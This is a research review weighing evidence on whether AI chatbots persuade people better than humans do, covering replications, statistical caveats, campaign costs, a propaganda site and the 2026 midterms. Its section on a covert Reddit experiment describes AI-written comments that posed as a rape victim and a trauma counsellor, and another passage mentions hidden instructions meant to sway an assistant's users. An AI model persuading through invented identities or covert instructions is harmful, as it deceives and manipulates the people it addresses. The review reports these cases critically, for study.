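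The two analyses also differ in their results by subject. In the combined model by Hölbling and colleagues, AI did better on health than on politics. In the automated analysis, it did better on politics (0.18) than on health (−0.02), but six of the seven political estimates come from the three experiments that seem to have been counted twice. Neither pattern is strong enough to guide decisions about where to use AI.

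The automated search ran in July 2026, but the newest models it covered were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. It therefore does not show what the average would be for models from 2026.

### Comparisons within and between studies

More papers would make the average more precise but wouldn't necessarily explain the spread. All the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 estimates that Hölbling and colleagues pooled came from single messages, and all the Claude estimates came from conversations. They found that the average moved from a slight human lead in the earliest studies to roughly zero once they added studies from 2024 and 2025. Better models could have caused this shift, but so could the switch to conversation, as the researchers point out.

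An experiment avoids this problem if it varies one feature and keeps the others the same. Results also seem to vary less when a single team reuses the same design. Hackenburg and colleagues found no meaningful variation between their three experiments on opinion, although three are too few to rule it out.

The table separates contrasts made within a single study from those made only across studies. Most of the within-study evidence on format and model generation comes from studies without human persuaders, so it shows what makes AI more persuasive but not what increases its lead over people.

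| Feature | Contrast | Result | Source of the contrast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human comparator | AI against random laypeople or elite debaters | AI leads by 8.2 or 4.6 points | One study, with random matching (Hackenburg and colleagues) |
| Format | GPT-4o in conversation or in a 200-word message | Opinion moves 9.0 or 6.1 points | One study, with random assignment but no human persuaders (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*) |
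| Format | AI's lead over people in single messages, compared with conversations | *g* lower by 0.05, not significant | Different studies (Hölbling and colleagues) |
| Outcome | Believing or sharing false claims by GPT-4 and by people | Believed: 36% and 50%. Would share: 12% and 12% | One study, with the same readers (Bashardoust and colleagues) |
| Outcome | Telling an AI to inform people about the issue, or to persuade in other ways | Opinion: 0.20 or 0.07 standard deviations. Signing: 12 or 13 percentage points | One study, with random assignment but no human persuaders (*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*) |
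| Outcome | Intentions compared with attitudes | AI behind people on intentions, no significant difference on attitudes | Mostly different studies, with older kinds of AI (Huang and Wang) |
| Model generation | Two versions of GPT-4o | 3.5 points apart | One study, but no human persuaders (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*) |
| Model generation | GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 compared with GPT-4 | *g* lower by 0.06 alone, higher by 0.22 in the combined model | Different studies (Hölbling and colleagues) |
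| Model generation | GPT-4 without personal data, or models from 2025 and 2026, against laypeople in conversation | No clear lead, or a lead of 8.2 points | Different studies, with different rules and message lengths |

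## What has been replicated and what survives reanalysis

The best-replicated finding is that a conversation with an AI can change people's beliefs, but most of the experiments showing this had no human persuaders. Researchers who found that AI was more persuasive than people in conversation have replicated their result, and a study that shares authors with theirs partly replicated it. No independent team appears to have repeated any of the best-known comparisons using the original method. Corrections and revisions have so far not changed the direction of the main results, but they have changed at least one important effect size.

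### Conspiracy beliefs: many repeats, no human persuaders

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo argued with people about a conspiracy theory each of them believed. Belief in the theory fell by an average of 20%, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The study compared AI with no persuasion, so it can't show whether a person would have done as well.

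In June 2026, *Science* attached an expression of concern to the paper, a notice that warns readers of a problem while the editors look into it. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the screening rules in the paper did not match those in the analysis code, and that an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset. The researchers themselves reported both faults to the journal and sent it a corrected analysis. They say its results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

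Correction files appeared in the public dataset *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) on 29 September 2026. The dataset's description now lists 2,044 conspiracy believers in the main analyses. The researchers say the correction changes some of the paper's values but not its conclusion.

New experiments are better evidence than a recalculation by the original team. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College, but the article gives no effect sizes.

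Members of the original team have also replicated the effect several times. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested it on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. The AI reduced their confidence in those claims compared with a neutral conversation and with a simple statement that the claim was wrong. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, found the effect for much older and more hostile beliefs. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found it among 955 people, even when they thought the AI was a human.

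Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, told several models to argue for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. Across four experiments with 3,996 Americans, the models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. This makes it more likely that the original reduction in conspiracy belief came from a general ability to persuade rather than some special power of true facts.

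*Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025), subtitled "Replicating Costello, Rand, Pennycook (2024)", adds little as a replication. It looked at people who tried the chatbot on the researchers' website. Of these, 61% became less certain of their theory, 17% became more certain and 23% did not change. The website had no control group, so some of the fall in certainty could come from people giving a less extreme answer the second time they were asked.

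### Repeats of comparisons with people

No independent team appears to have directly replicated the debate study by Salvi and colleagues, the tweet study by Spitale and colleagues, the propaganda study by Goldstein and colleagues or the expert experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. A new team could replicate the tweet and propaganda studies with little effort by showing the same texts to new readers. The existing evidence comes from conceptual replications, and much of it is less favourable to AI than the original studies.

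Salvi and colleagues reported that GPT-4 had its largest advantage in debates when it was given personal data. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* and Argyle and colleagues later found little benefit from such data. Neither study repeated the debates, but both make it less likely that personal data would give a large advantage if they were repeated.

The evidence is mixed on whether an AI without such data is more persuasive than ordinary people. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) is a revision of Schoenegger and colleagues' paper on the quiz in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat paid human persuaders. The new title adds "When" to the original claim that LLMs are more persuasive than such people. This fits the results better, because DeepSeek v3 had no significant overall lead in the team's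 second study. Liu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Havin and colleagues, in which people discussed controversial topics in Hebrew. LLMs were about as persuasive as human partners, even when participants knew they were talking to an AI.

In the closest test of the original finding on false tweets, Bashardoust and colleagues found the opposite result, with GPT-4's false claims less believable than human ones. They used a different model and different materials, so by Nosek and Errington's standard they were testing how widely the original finding applies. Their result suggests that it does not apply very widely.

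The table sorts the main findings by the kind of repeat they have had.

| Finding | Repeated by the same team | Tested by others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI lowers belief in conspiracy theories (no human persuaders) | Yes, on several kinds of theory | Yes, in two experiments according to Nyhan |
| LLM messages match those of motivated amateurs (Bai and colleagues) | Yes, with a second policy and a newer model | Similar result for Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) |
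| GPT-3's false tweets fool more readers (Spitale and colleagues) | No | Opposite result for GPT-4's false claims (Bashardoust and colleagues) |
| GPT-3's propaganda comes close to the original (Goldstein and colleagues) | No | No significant difference in credibility for a Russian campaign's articles (PsyPost) |
| GPT-4 with personal data beats strangers in debate (Salvi and colleagues) | No | Personal data added little in a study without human persuaders |
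| AI beats laypeople and experts in conversation (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Yes, in three experiments on opinions | Partly, in a quiz with some of the same authors (Liu and colleagues) |

### The same names on different papers

Ben Tappin is an author of at least six of the large studies: the expert experiments, the quiz, the comparison of 24 models, the *Science* study of persuasion strategies, the petition experiments, and Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues' comparison with political consultants. Kobi Hackenburg is an author of all of these except the quiz. Francesco Salvi led the GPT-4 debates and was one of the lead authors of the quiz. David Rand is an author of the *Science* study and the conspiracy research.

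Shared methods are normal in a young field and make results easier to compare, but a second study can't expose a weakness it shares with the first. The expert experiments used an information-heavy strategy that the *Science* study had found most effective, and, like that study, they measured opinions straight after a text chat. If that set-up exaggerates the persuasive power of information, both will have the same error. The quiz and the expert experiments also both recruited participants through Prolific.

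Researchers outside this group have also found that AI conversations can change political attitudes. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports two preregistered trials with representative American samples in which a chatbot significantly reduced polarisation. But no team without ties to the original authors has recruited its own skilled persuaders and tested them against a current model.

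### One unusual text can create an "AI effect"

Suppose researchers collect five AI texts and five human texts on one policy, and 200 people read each text. The table shows how many points each text shifts its readers' views.

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 | Text 5 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 13 | 5 |
| Human | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The AI texts lead by 2 points. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 15, a standard analysis of the 2,000 readers gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 3.3, so the lead is statistically significant. But the lead comes entirely from one of the five AI texts, and the other four did no better than the human ones.

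The interval from 0.7 to 3.3 shows how new readers would probably respond to these ten texts. To generalize to other AI text, researchers must treat the texts as a sample too. The averages for the five AI texts have a standard deviation of about 4.5, which gives the 2-point lead a standard error of 2.0 and an interval from −3.6 to 7.6. Recruiting 20,000 readers would make the first interval much narrower but would barely change the second, which only more texts would narrow substantially.

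The small number of texts is a concern for the vaccination appeals by Karinshak and colleagues, with ten messages on each side, and for the propaganda study, with six original articles. It is less of a concern for Bai and colleagues, who used 50 messages from each source. The usual remedy is to collect many texts and use a statistical model that allows for differences between them.

In conversation studies, the results can also depend on which persuaders took part. Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model that allowed for differences between individual persuaders, so a few very strong or very weak debaters could not make the average look more certain than it was. The donation experiment used only one AI model, one set of instructions and canvassers from one firm, so it is weaker evidence about AI and fundraisers in general.

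### Participants who guess the aim

People who rate a policy, hear a stranger argue for it and then rate it again can probably guess what the researchers are looking for. Some will change their rating to be helpful. In the three opinion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 4,055 people had 16,088 conversations, an average of about four each on different issues. The aim must have been fairly obvious by the third or fourth.

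Participants' wish to please the researchers would inflate the measured effects of both AI and human persuaders, so most of the inflation should cancel out when the two are compared. It is a bigger problem for the claim that AI persuades at all, because people in the control group had no reason to think the researchers wanted a particular answer.

Participants could still distort the comparison if they were more eager to please one kind of partner, AI or human. Many participants may have worked out from the speed and length of the replies that they were talking to an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for how many conversations each person had already had, and part of the AI's lead was still detectable months later.

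A more direct solution is to reward accuracy, as the quiz did, so that people lose out if they choose a wrong answer to please the persuader. Liu and colleagues report that quiz takers still chose the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for it, compared with 35.4% when human persuaders did.

### People who leave before the end

In the first two expert experiments, people matched with a human dropped out more often than those in the AI and control groups, possibly because they got bored waiting for the debater to type. Overall dropout was 5.0% in the first experiment and 4.3% in the second.

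Hackenburg and colleagues dealt with this by calculating Lee bounds, which show how much the people who dropped out could have changed the result. Suppose 1,000 people start a conversation with each kind of persuader, and 970 finish with the AI but only 940 with a human. The AI group has 30 extra finishers who might have dropped out if they had talked to a human. To get the most pessimistic estimate, the researchers would remove the 30 people in the AI group who moved furthest towards the persuader's side.

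If all 970 moved by 13 points on average and those 30 moved by 70, the remaining 940 moved by about 11.2. If the human group moved by 7, the AI's lead falls from 6 points to 4.2. In the actual data, the bounds on the AI's lead over people also stayed above zero. The method assumes that talking to an AI made nobody more likely to leave, which is plausible here but can't be checked for each person. Even so, uneven dropout is unlikely to explain the AI's advantage.

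### Many tests in one study

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether 14 characteristics of the participants changed the size of the AI's lead. Running many tests raises the risk of false positives. If a study tests 20 unrelated outcomes and none has a real effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level. After they applied a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries, two characteristics remained significant, initial opinion and knowledge of the issue. The AI's lead was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. It was significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups.

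The paper does not correct the main comparisons with each human group for multiple testing, because each was preregistered as a separate test. A correction would hardly matter there, since all of their *p*-values were below 0.001. The canvassers' effect on donations is more fragile, because its *p*-value in the first version of the paper was 0.048, and even a mild correction could push that above the 0.05 threshold.

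Several significant results in one study can also reflect a single finding. After the donation conversations, participants rated their partner on 14 questions about seven persuasion techniques, such as helping them plan a donation. The AI scored higher on all 14, although the researchers had told it to use only one of the techniques. It may have used the others anyway, but participants who were impressed by a conversation might also have given high ratings on every question. In that case, the 14 results would mostly measure one overall impression.

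### Models and transcripts that nobody else can use

Companies replace their models, often within a year or two, and can withdraw the old versions. This is only a minor problem for studies of single messages, because researchers can save the texts. Anyone with the 220 tweets that Spitale and colleagues used can repeat that experiment without GPT-3. Repeating a study of conversations requires the model itself, because it has to answer whatever the participant types.

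The expert experiments used only commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the developers withdraw these models, no one can repeat the experiments exactly. A model's name may not be enough to identify it, because two versions of GPT-4o in the *Science* study differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points, about three-quarters of the AI's lead over elite debaters. Researchers can reduce the problem by recording the exact version, as Liu and colleagues did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and by including at least one model whose weights anyone can download and keep. Repeating a study with a newer model is still worthwhile, but a different result could come from the model as easily as from a flaw in the original study.

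Other researchers can rerun the statistical analyses of the expert experiments because Hackenburg and colleagues published their data and code. They withheld the full transcripts because conversations often contain personal details, and because someone could use transcripts labelled with their effect on opinion to train a more persuasive model. Both are good reasons, and the second is stronger because the *Science* study found that training of this general kind can work.

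Outsiders can recalculate the AI's lead from the ratings, but they can't fully check the explanation that the AI won by supplying more information. That explanation depends on software's counts of factual claims in the transcripts, and the published data include the counts but not the transcripts. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the software missed the debaters' vaguer claims or split the AI's sentences into too many claims. Giving a few vetted researchers access on a secure computer would allow that check without releasing the conversations.

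### When the numbers change

Hackenburg and colleagues report that the AI led elite debaters by either 6.0 or 4.6 points, depending on which AI results are used. The debaters took part without coaching only in the first experiment, where the AI led by 6.0 points. The lead falls to 4.6 points when the debaters' uncoached results are compared with the AI's average across all three opinion experiments, because the AI did somewhat worse in the later ones.

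The 6.0 figure is better for judging who won, because it compares people randomly assigned at the same time. The 4.6 figure is a reasonable estimate of how the debaters would compare with a typical AI from the whole project. The confidence intervals (4.6 to 7.4 and 3.1 to 6.1, respectively) overlap, and neither comes close to zero.

The change in the donation result is harder to explain. Both versions of the paper describe the same experiment with Claude Opus 4.6 and the 18 canvassers, but their estimates differ. The table shows these estimates in percentage points of the £1 bonus, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

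| | First version | Second version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's effect | 17.2 (11.3 to 23.1) | 21.3 (16.6 to 26.0) |
| Canvassers' effect | 6.4 (0.0 to 12.8) | 6.6 (1.5 to 11.6) |
| AI's lead | 10.8 (6.4 to 15.1) | 14.7 (11.3 to 18.1) |

The reason for the revision is unclear. A change in the control group's average alone would have moved the AI's effect and the canvassers' effect by the same amount, but the AI's rose by 4.1 points and the canvassers' by only 0.2. The simplest explanation is that the researchers changed which donations from the AI group they counted, or how they adjusted them. The intervals also became narrower, possibly because the researchers used a different statistical model or a larger sample.

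The revision matters for the paper's claim that the AI was more than three times as effective as the canvassers, because the first version's figures give a ratio of only 2.7. Other results have changed less. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), the preprint of the GPT-4 debates, reported an 81.7% increase in odds for GPT-4 with personal data, compared with 81.2% in the published paper. A later correction to the published paper concerned the comparison between GPT-4 with and without personal data, not GPT-4's advantage over people.

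The AI's lead in donations is well above zero in both versions, so the conclusion that it raised more money than the canvassers still holds after the revision. The size of the lead is less certain than either interval alone suggests, because the two intervals together range from about 6p to 18p per person.

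## From paid experiments to ordinary life

AI can persuade people who have agreed to listen to it, but there is little evidence that it persuades many people outside experiments. Most people ignore most political messages, whoever writes them. In the 2026 US midterms, one campaign's chatbots reportedly got replies from only 1.7% of the voters it targeted. Findings from the studies closest to ordinary life conflict. A propaganda site's articles were about as persuasive after it adopted AI as before, while AI comments on a Reddit forum changed minds far more often than human ones.

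### What experiments supply

Paid participants read the message because their fee depends on finishing the survey. They have also agreed to discuss politics with a stranger, which most people would refuse to do on their doorstep. They usually hear only one persuader, arguing one side, before they give their final rating, whereas voters in an election also get texts from the opposing campaign.

These conditions help human persuaders too, so they don't necessarily bias the comparison between people and AI. But they probably help long messages more than short ones. The AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' debater experiments sent almost 300 words at a time to people paid to read them. Someone on a bus might stop after two lines and miss the AI's extra facts.

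Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, adds that people who volunteer for such a conversation may not hold their views very strongly, and that participants tend to treat the AI as a trusted source. If so, experiments overestimate the effect on a typical voter, even one who does listen.

### The cost of getting someone to listen

Voters must receive a message before they can accept or reject it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) measured these two steps separately. In the first experiment, 5,198 people chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, watched a three-minute video of a teacher, or watched an unrelated video. Claude and the teacher both argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower fees that state colleges charge local residents. Claude moved opinion by 0.36 points on a five-point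 scale, and the teacher moved it by 0.35.

A second experiment, with 5,267 people, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on three policies. Claude and the advertisements increased the share of supporters by about the same amount, and the advertisements did slightly better on the five-point scale. Because the human-made messages were videos, neither experiment shows whether AI writes better than people. But a campaign deciding how to spend its money would make this kind of comparison.

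Chen and colleagues then estimated what each method would cost in practice:

cost per persuaded person = cost of reaching one person ÷ (effect in the experiment × share of the effect that survives outside it)

They took the experiment's effect to be the increase in support that remained about a month later, roughly 5 percentage points. The table lists their other assumptions.

| Method | Cost of reaching one person | Share of the effect assumed to survive | Cost per persuaded person |
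| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 1% | $100 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta | $3.68 | 100% | $74 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta with a $1 payment | $2.64 | 100% | $53 |
| Chatbot, with participants from Prolific | $2.39 | 100% | $48 |

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, cites the published range for chatbots, $48 to $75, as a sign that persuasion is now cheap. But chatbots are cheaper than advertisements in this calculation only under the assumption that chatbots keep their whole effect outside the experiment while advertisements keep 1% of theirs. The 1% was the lowest estimate from 12 academics and campaign practitioners. Their median estimate was 14%, which would lower the cost of advertising to about $7 per persuaded person.

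A conversation costs 48 to 74 times as much as showing someone an advertisement. If the two have equal effects in the experiment, a chatbot is therefore cheaper for the same amount of persuasion only if it keeps at least 48 times as large a share of its effect in ordinary life. If advertisements keep more than about 2% of their effect, no chatbot in the table can be cheaper, even if it keeps 100%. Chatbots may well keep a larger share than advertisements, because someone who chooses to start a conversation is probably paying more attention than someone waiting for a YouTube video. But Chen and colleagues found from the transcripts that people recruited through Meta seemed less persuadable or less willing to engage than those from Prolific, so 100% is too high.

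Chatbots are also harder to use on a large scale. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering $1, 73 (0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so persuading 5% of them would produce only 5,500 supporters. The researchers measured support for a policy, but they call these supporters "votes", even though someone can change their mind about college fees without changing how they vote.

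In experiments, newer models have been more persuasive than advertisements. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. On college fees, conversations with four models available in August 2025 raised the share of supporters by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short campaign video.

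The result for the minimum wage is weaker because a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page. The models increased opposition to a $15 minimum by 13.6 points. For comparison, the researchers used the advertisement's 9.7-point effect from the 2025 study and reweighted it to match the new participants, which reduced it to 5.9. The AI's lead is 7.7 points with the reweighting and 3.9 without it.

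The 2026 paper doesn't estimate the cost of reaching people. On college fees, the models were about 1.5 times as persuasive as the video, which is a small advantage if reaching each person costs 50 times as much. A campaign would benefit more from a cheaper way to start conversations than from a better model.

The 2026 experiments also cast some doubt on whether supplying information is always the best strategy. Chen and colleagues used the same instruction to supply information as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* and found no overall benefit. The instruction seemed to help Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly (20.3 points compared with 17.4 for a plain instruction to persuade), but GPT-5 did much worse with it (11.0 compared with 20.4). Hackenburg and colleagues gave the information strategy to every model in their opinion experiments, so some of their GPT models might have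 done better with simpler instructions.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

Wack and colleagues' study of a Russian-linked propaganda site has the advantage of using texts from a real campaign. The site, DC Weekly, posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023 it copied stories almost word for word, mostly from the right-wing site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. It then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media. Wack and colleagues could date the change because some published articles contained notes from the model, including one that described the article as favouring Republicans and Trump.

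The site's daily output rose 2.4-fold compared with its more active period before the switch. Output had dropped in the two months before the switch, so a comparison with those months would have made AI's contribution look larger. The researchers can't rule out that other changes inside the operation contributed to the increase.

Wack and colleagues measured breadth by using software to estimate the mix of 28 topics in each article. They then calculated the entropy of each mix, which is zero when an article has one topic and higher when it is spread more evenly across several. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This shows that articles mixed more topics on average, but not that the site as a whole covered more. A site with 28 articles, each entirely about a different topic, would cover all 28 topics but have an average entropy of zero. The wider range of sources is better evidence of breadth,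 because AI could translate Russian articles and add a partisan slant to mainstream ones.

To compare persuasion and credibility, the researchers randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it, and showed them to 880 American adults recruited through Prolific. Both sets substantially increased agreement with the articles' main points. The older articles increased agreement slightly more, but the difference was not significant. Readers found the site about equally credible in both periods.

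These articles are more realistic than ones researchers generate for a study, but the readers were still paid to read them. Ten articles per period is also a small sample. The result supports the claim that the propagandists could publish more without becoming less persuasive, but doesn't show that AI improved their writing.

Wack and colleagues think most of the articles served mainly to make the site look genuine, rather than to persuade readers, so that it could pass off a few invented stories as news. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated one false story about Ukraine's president buying luxury yachts. AI could help such a story spread by filling the rest of the site, even if nobody found the AI's articles especially convincing.

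### A secret test on Reddit

The most favourable result for AI outside a paid study comes from an experiment that its subjects didn't know about. On the forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion for others to challenge and award a "delta" to any comment that makes them reconsider. Anonymous researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI comments there for four months from November 2024 and described the experiment in a short summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

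For each post, software drafted 16 replies, and an LLM chose the best one through a knockout tournament. A researcher reviewed the winner before it went online. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of AI comment. For one kind, the models also received the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another LLM had inferred from the person's previous posts.

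| Type of comment | Share that earned a delta (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- |
| AI, given only the post | 17% (12% to 23%) |
| AI, also given personal details | 18% (13% to 25%) |
| AI, trained on comments that had earned deltas | 9% (5% to 14%) |
| Human | 3% (2% to 3%) |

The researchers randomly assigned only the three AI versions. Human users chose which posts to answer and how much effort to put in, and the 3% covers every direct reply to a post, however careless. Each AI comment was the best of 16 drafts. The researchers therefore also compared the AI with "experts", users who had earned at least 30 deltas before the year they examined. The AI that saw only the post had a higher success rate than about 96% of them. This comparison is fairer and still very favourable to AI, although the experts chose their own posts.

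The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but left out 583 that were later deleted, which could have biased the result if people who disliked the AI's comment were more likely to delete their post. If the three groups were about equal in size, the remaining 478 posts produced about 70 deltas. Even if none of the deleted posts would have produced one, the AI's success rate would be 6.6%, more than twice the human rate, so deleted posts alone are unlikely to explain the AI's lead.

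Lying might explain more of it. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. An argument about sexual violence may carry more weight from someone who claims to have experienced it. The experiment can't separate the effect of the AI's writing quality from the effect of an invented life story, which a human could also use.

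In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) argues that the dishonesty makes the experiment more realistic, because people who use AI for harmful persuasion will lie too. That is a good reason to use the result to judge the danger from fraudsters, but not to conclude that AI writes more persuasively than people, unless the human writers are also free to lie.

The forum also removes the problem of getting people's attention, because its users ask strangers to challenge them. Its rules require every direct reply to dispute some part of the post, so even the commenters competing with the AI for the delta were arguing against the poster. A voter who hasn't asked to hear counterarguments is much harder to reach.

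By contrast, LLMs and human partners were about equally persuasive in Havin and colleagues' Hebrew discussions. Who the LLMs were compared with probably explains part of the difference, because a conversation partner has to respond to what the other person says, while a Reddit user can post one dismissive line and leave.

Nobody on the forum had consented to the experiment, and it broke the forum's rule against AI comments. The researchers apologised for this but argued that the subject's importance justified it. The information scientist Casey Fiesler, quoted by Retraction Watch, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I’ve ever seen". The university's ethics committee had approved the study, and the forum's moderators say the lead researcher later received a formal warning.

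At first, the university told the moderators that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. It later said the results would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

Without a full paper or data, other researchers can't check how the team calculated the human rate or which comments contained lies. The result is a reason to take AI persuasion outside paid studies seriously, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

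### Campaign chatbots in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns in the 2026 midterms used LLMs to text voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes systems that can hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters care about and sometimes trying to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, used one even though he says he is "personally pretty against AI".

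Few voters seem to have replied. Tadepalli, citing the CBS report, writes that 1.7% of the voters targeted by one campaign responded, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. In Wisconsin, Defend Our Courts used an AI assistant to text more than 1.1 million undecided voters. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that over 10,000 responded, or about 0.9%.

These low response rates may reflect what people think of campaign texts in general, so they don't show that voters dislike AI's writing. In WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, the Republican strategist Eric Wilson says that a human almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over once someone replies.

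A simple calculation shows how much the response rate matters:

average shift = share who take part × shift among those who take part

Simon puts the average effect of a conversation in the largest experiment at about 10 points out of 100. If 1.7% of targeted voters reply and each moves 10 points, the whole targeted group moves 0.17 points on average. In Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, about 14% of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months. At that rate, 0.17 points would shrink to about 0.02.

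That 14% equals the experts' median estimate for advertisements, but one figure is the share of an effect that lasts over time and the other is the share that carries over from an experiment to real life. If both applied to campaign chatbots, the average shift would be about 0.003 points.

The low response rate also shrinks AI's advantage over people. In the experiments, AI moved opinion 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. If 1.7% of voters reply to either, the difference averaged across the targeted group is 0.1 points. A campaign might gain more from the number of conversations AI can handle than from its persuasiveness, because a few volunteers can't answer thousands of replies in a day.

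The table varies the assumptions. The last row uses invented figures for an assistant that people already consult.

| Situation | Share who take part | Shift among them | Average shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Campaign texts, everyone who replies | 1.7% | 10 points | 0.17 points |
| Texts in Wisconsin, everyone who replies | 0.9% | 10 points | 0.09 points |
| Campaign texts, only people engaged for an hour | 0.17% to 0.34% | 10 points | 0.02 to 0.03 points |
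| Everyday assistant | 20% | 1 point | 0.20 points |

A small average effect can still matter in a close race. If a campaign texts 100,000 people, 1,700 reply, and 5% of those change sides, it gains 85 supporters. The calculation leaves out people who repeat the chatbot's arguments to their friends, and it assumes that voters who reply are as persuadable as paid participants. Many who reply may already support the candidate or be writing to complain.

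### Chatbots that people already consult

A campaign has to interrupt voters, but people open an assistant such as ChatGPT for an answer. States United's *AI and Elections* cites a Pew survey from June 2026 in which about half of US adults used AI chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and roughly a quarter used them daily.

Reports differ on how many people use chatbots to look things up. States United says about four in ten adults do. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, says 42% of chatbot users do, which would be only about a fifth of adults. Either share is far larger than the 1.7% who answered a campaign's texts, although many of these people will never ask a chatbot about politics.

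McQue reports that chatbots have given voters wrong information and recommended candidates. A recommendation could influence someone who asked for it, even if no one designed the chatbot to persuade. But the 10-point effect comes from models instructed to argue for one side, so it is a poor guide to the effect of an ordinary answer. The one-point shift in the table is only an illustration, and the true figure could be larger or close to zero.

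Someone who controlled a popular assistant could also give it hidden instructions. Velez and colleagues tested this over eight weeks and found little effect on views about universal basic income, partly because the subject often didn't come up. An election would come up more often in the weeks before a vote. The study is evidence against a large effect from occasional hidden arguments, but it doesn't rule out an effect on voters who repeatedly ask an assistant whom to support.

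### Whether missing evidence means missing influence

Tadepalli argues that AI can win debates but can't make people listen. Simon also thinks attention is hard to get, but considers it one of several obstacles and says changing a view someone already holds is even harder. The response rates and the cost of starting conversations support the claim that attention is hard to get. Linch also gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments, and estimates that AI's persuasive ability, broadly defined, is between that of a typical person and a typical professional.

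Tadepalli also argues from the election results that if AI advertising had worked well, Republicans should have beaten their polls. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is reasonable evidence against an effect of several points, but weak evidence about a small one. Polls can be wrong by four points for many reasons, and the calculation for campaign texts predicts a shift of less than a fifth of a point. AI-generated advertisements are also a different technology from the conversations in the experiments.

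Foreign influence operations provide similar evidence. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models covered five, and Tadepalli notes that none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread. Some operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. However, OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and the most skilful ones may be the hardest to catch.

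The Reddit experiment shows that covert persuasion can go unnoticed. Its researchers say that no user raised concerns about AI in four months, even though the forum was full of people looking for flaws in arguments. An observer relying only on public signs would have concluded that AI was not persuading people there.

The more likely effective covert campaigns are to be discovered, the more a failure to find any should count as evidence against them. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that such campaigns exist. Finding none should lower that estimate to about 9% if they would be discovered 90% of the time, but only to about 41% if they would be discovered 30% of the time. A campaign that moved a national election by several points would probably leave traces in polls, spending or leaked documents, but one that moved a few thousand people might not.

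Even a well-designed field experiment would struggle to detect an average shift of 0.17 points. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points and are measured only once, researchers would need about 340,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the shift. That is far more than any of the experiments on AI persuasion has recruited.

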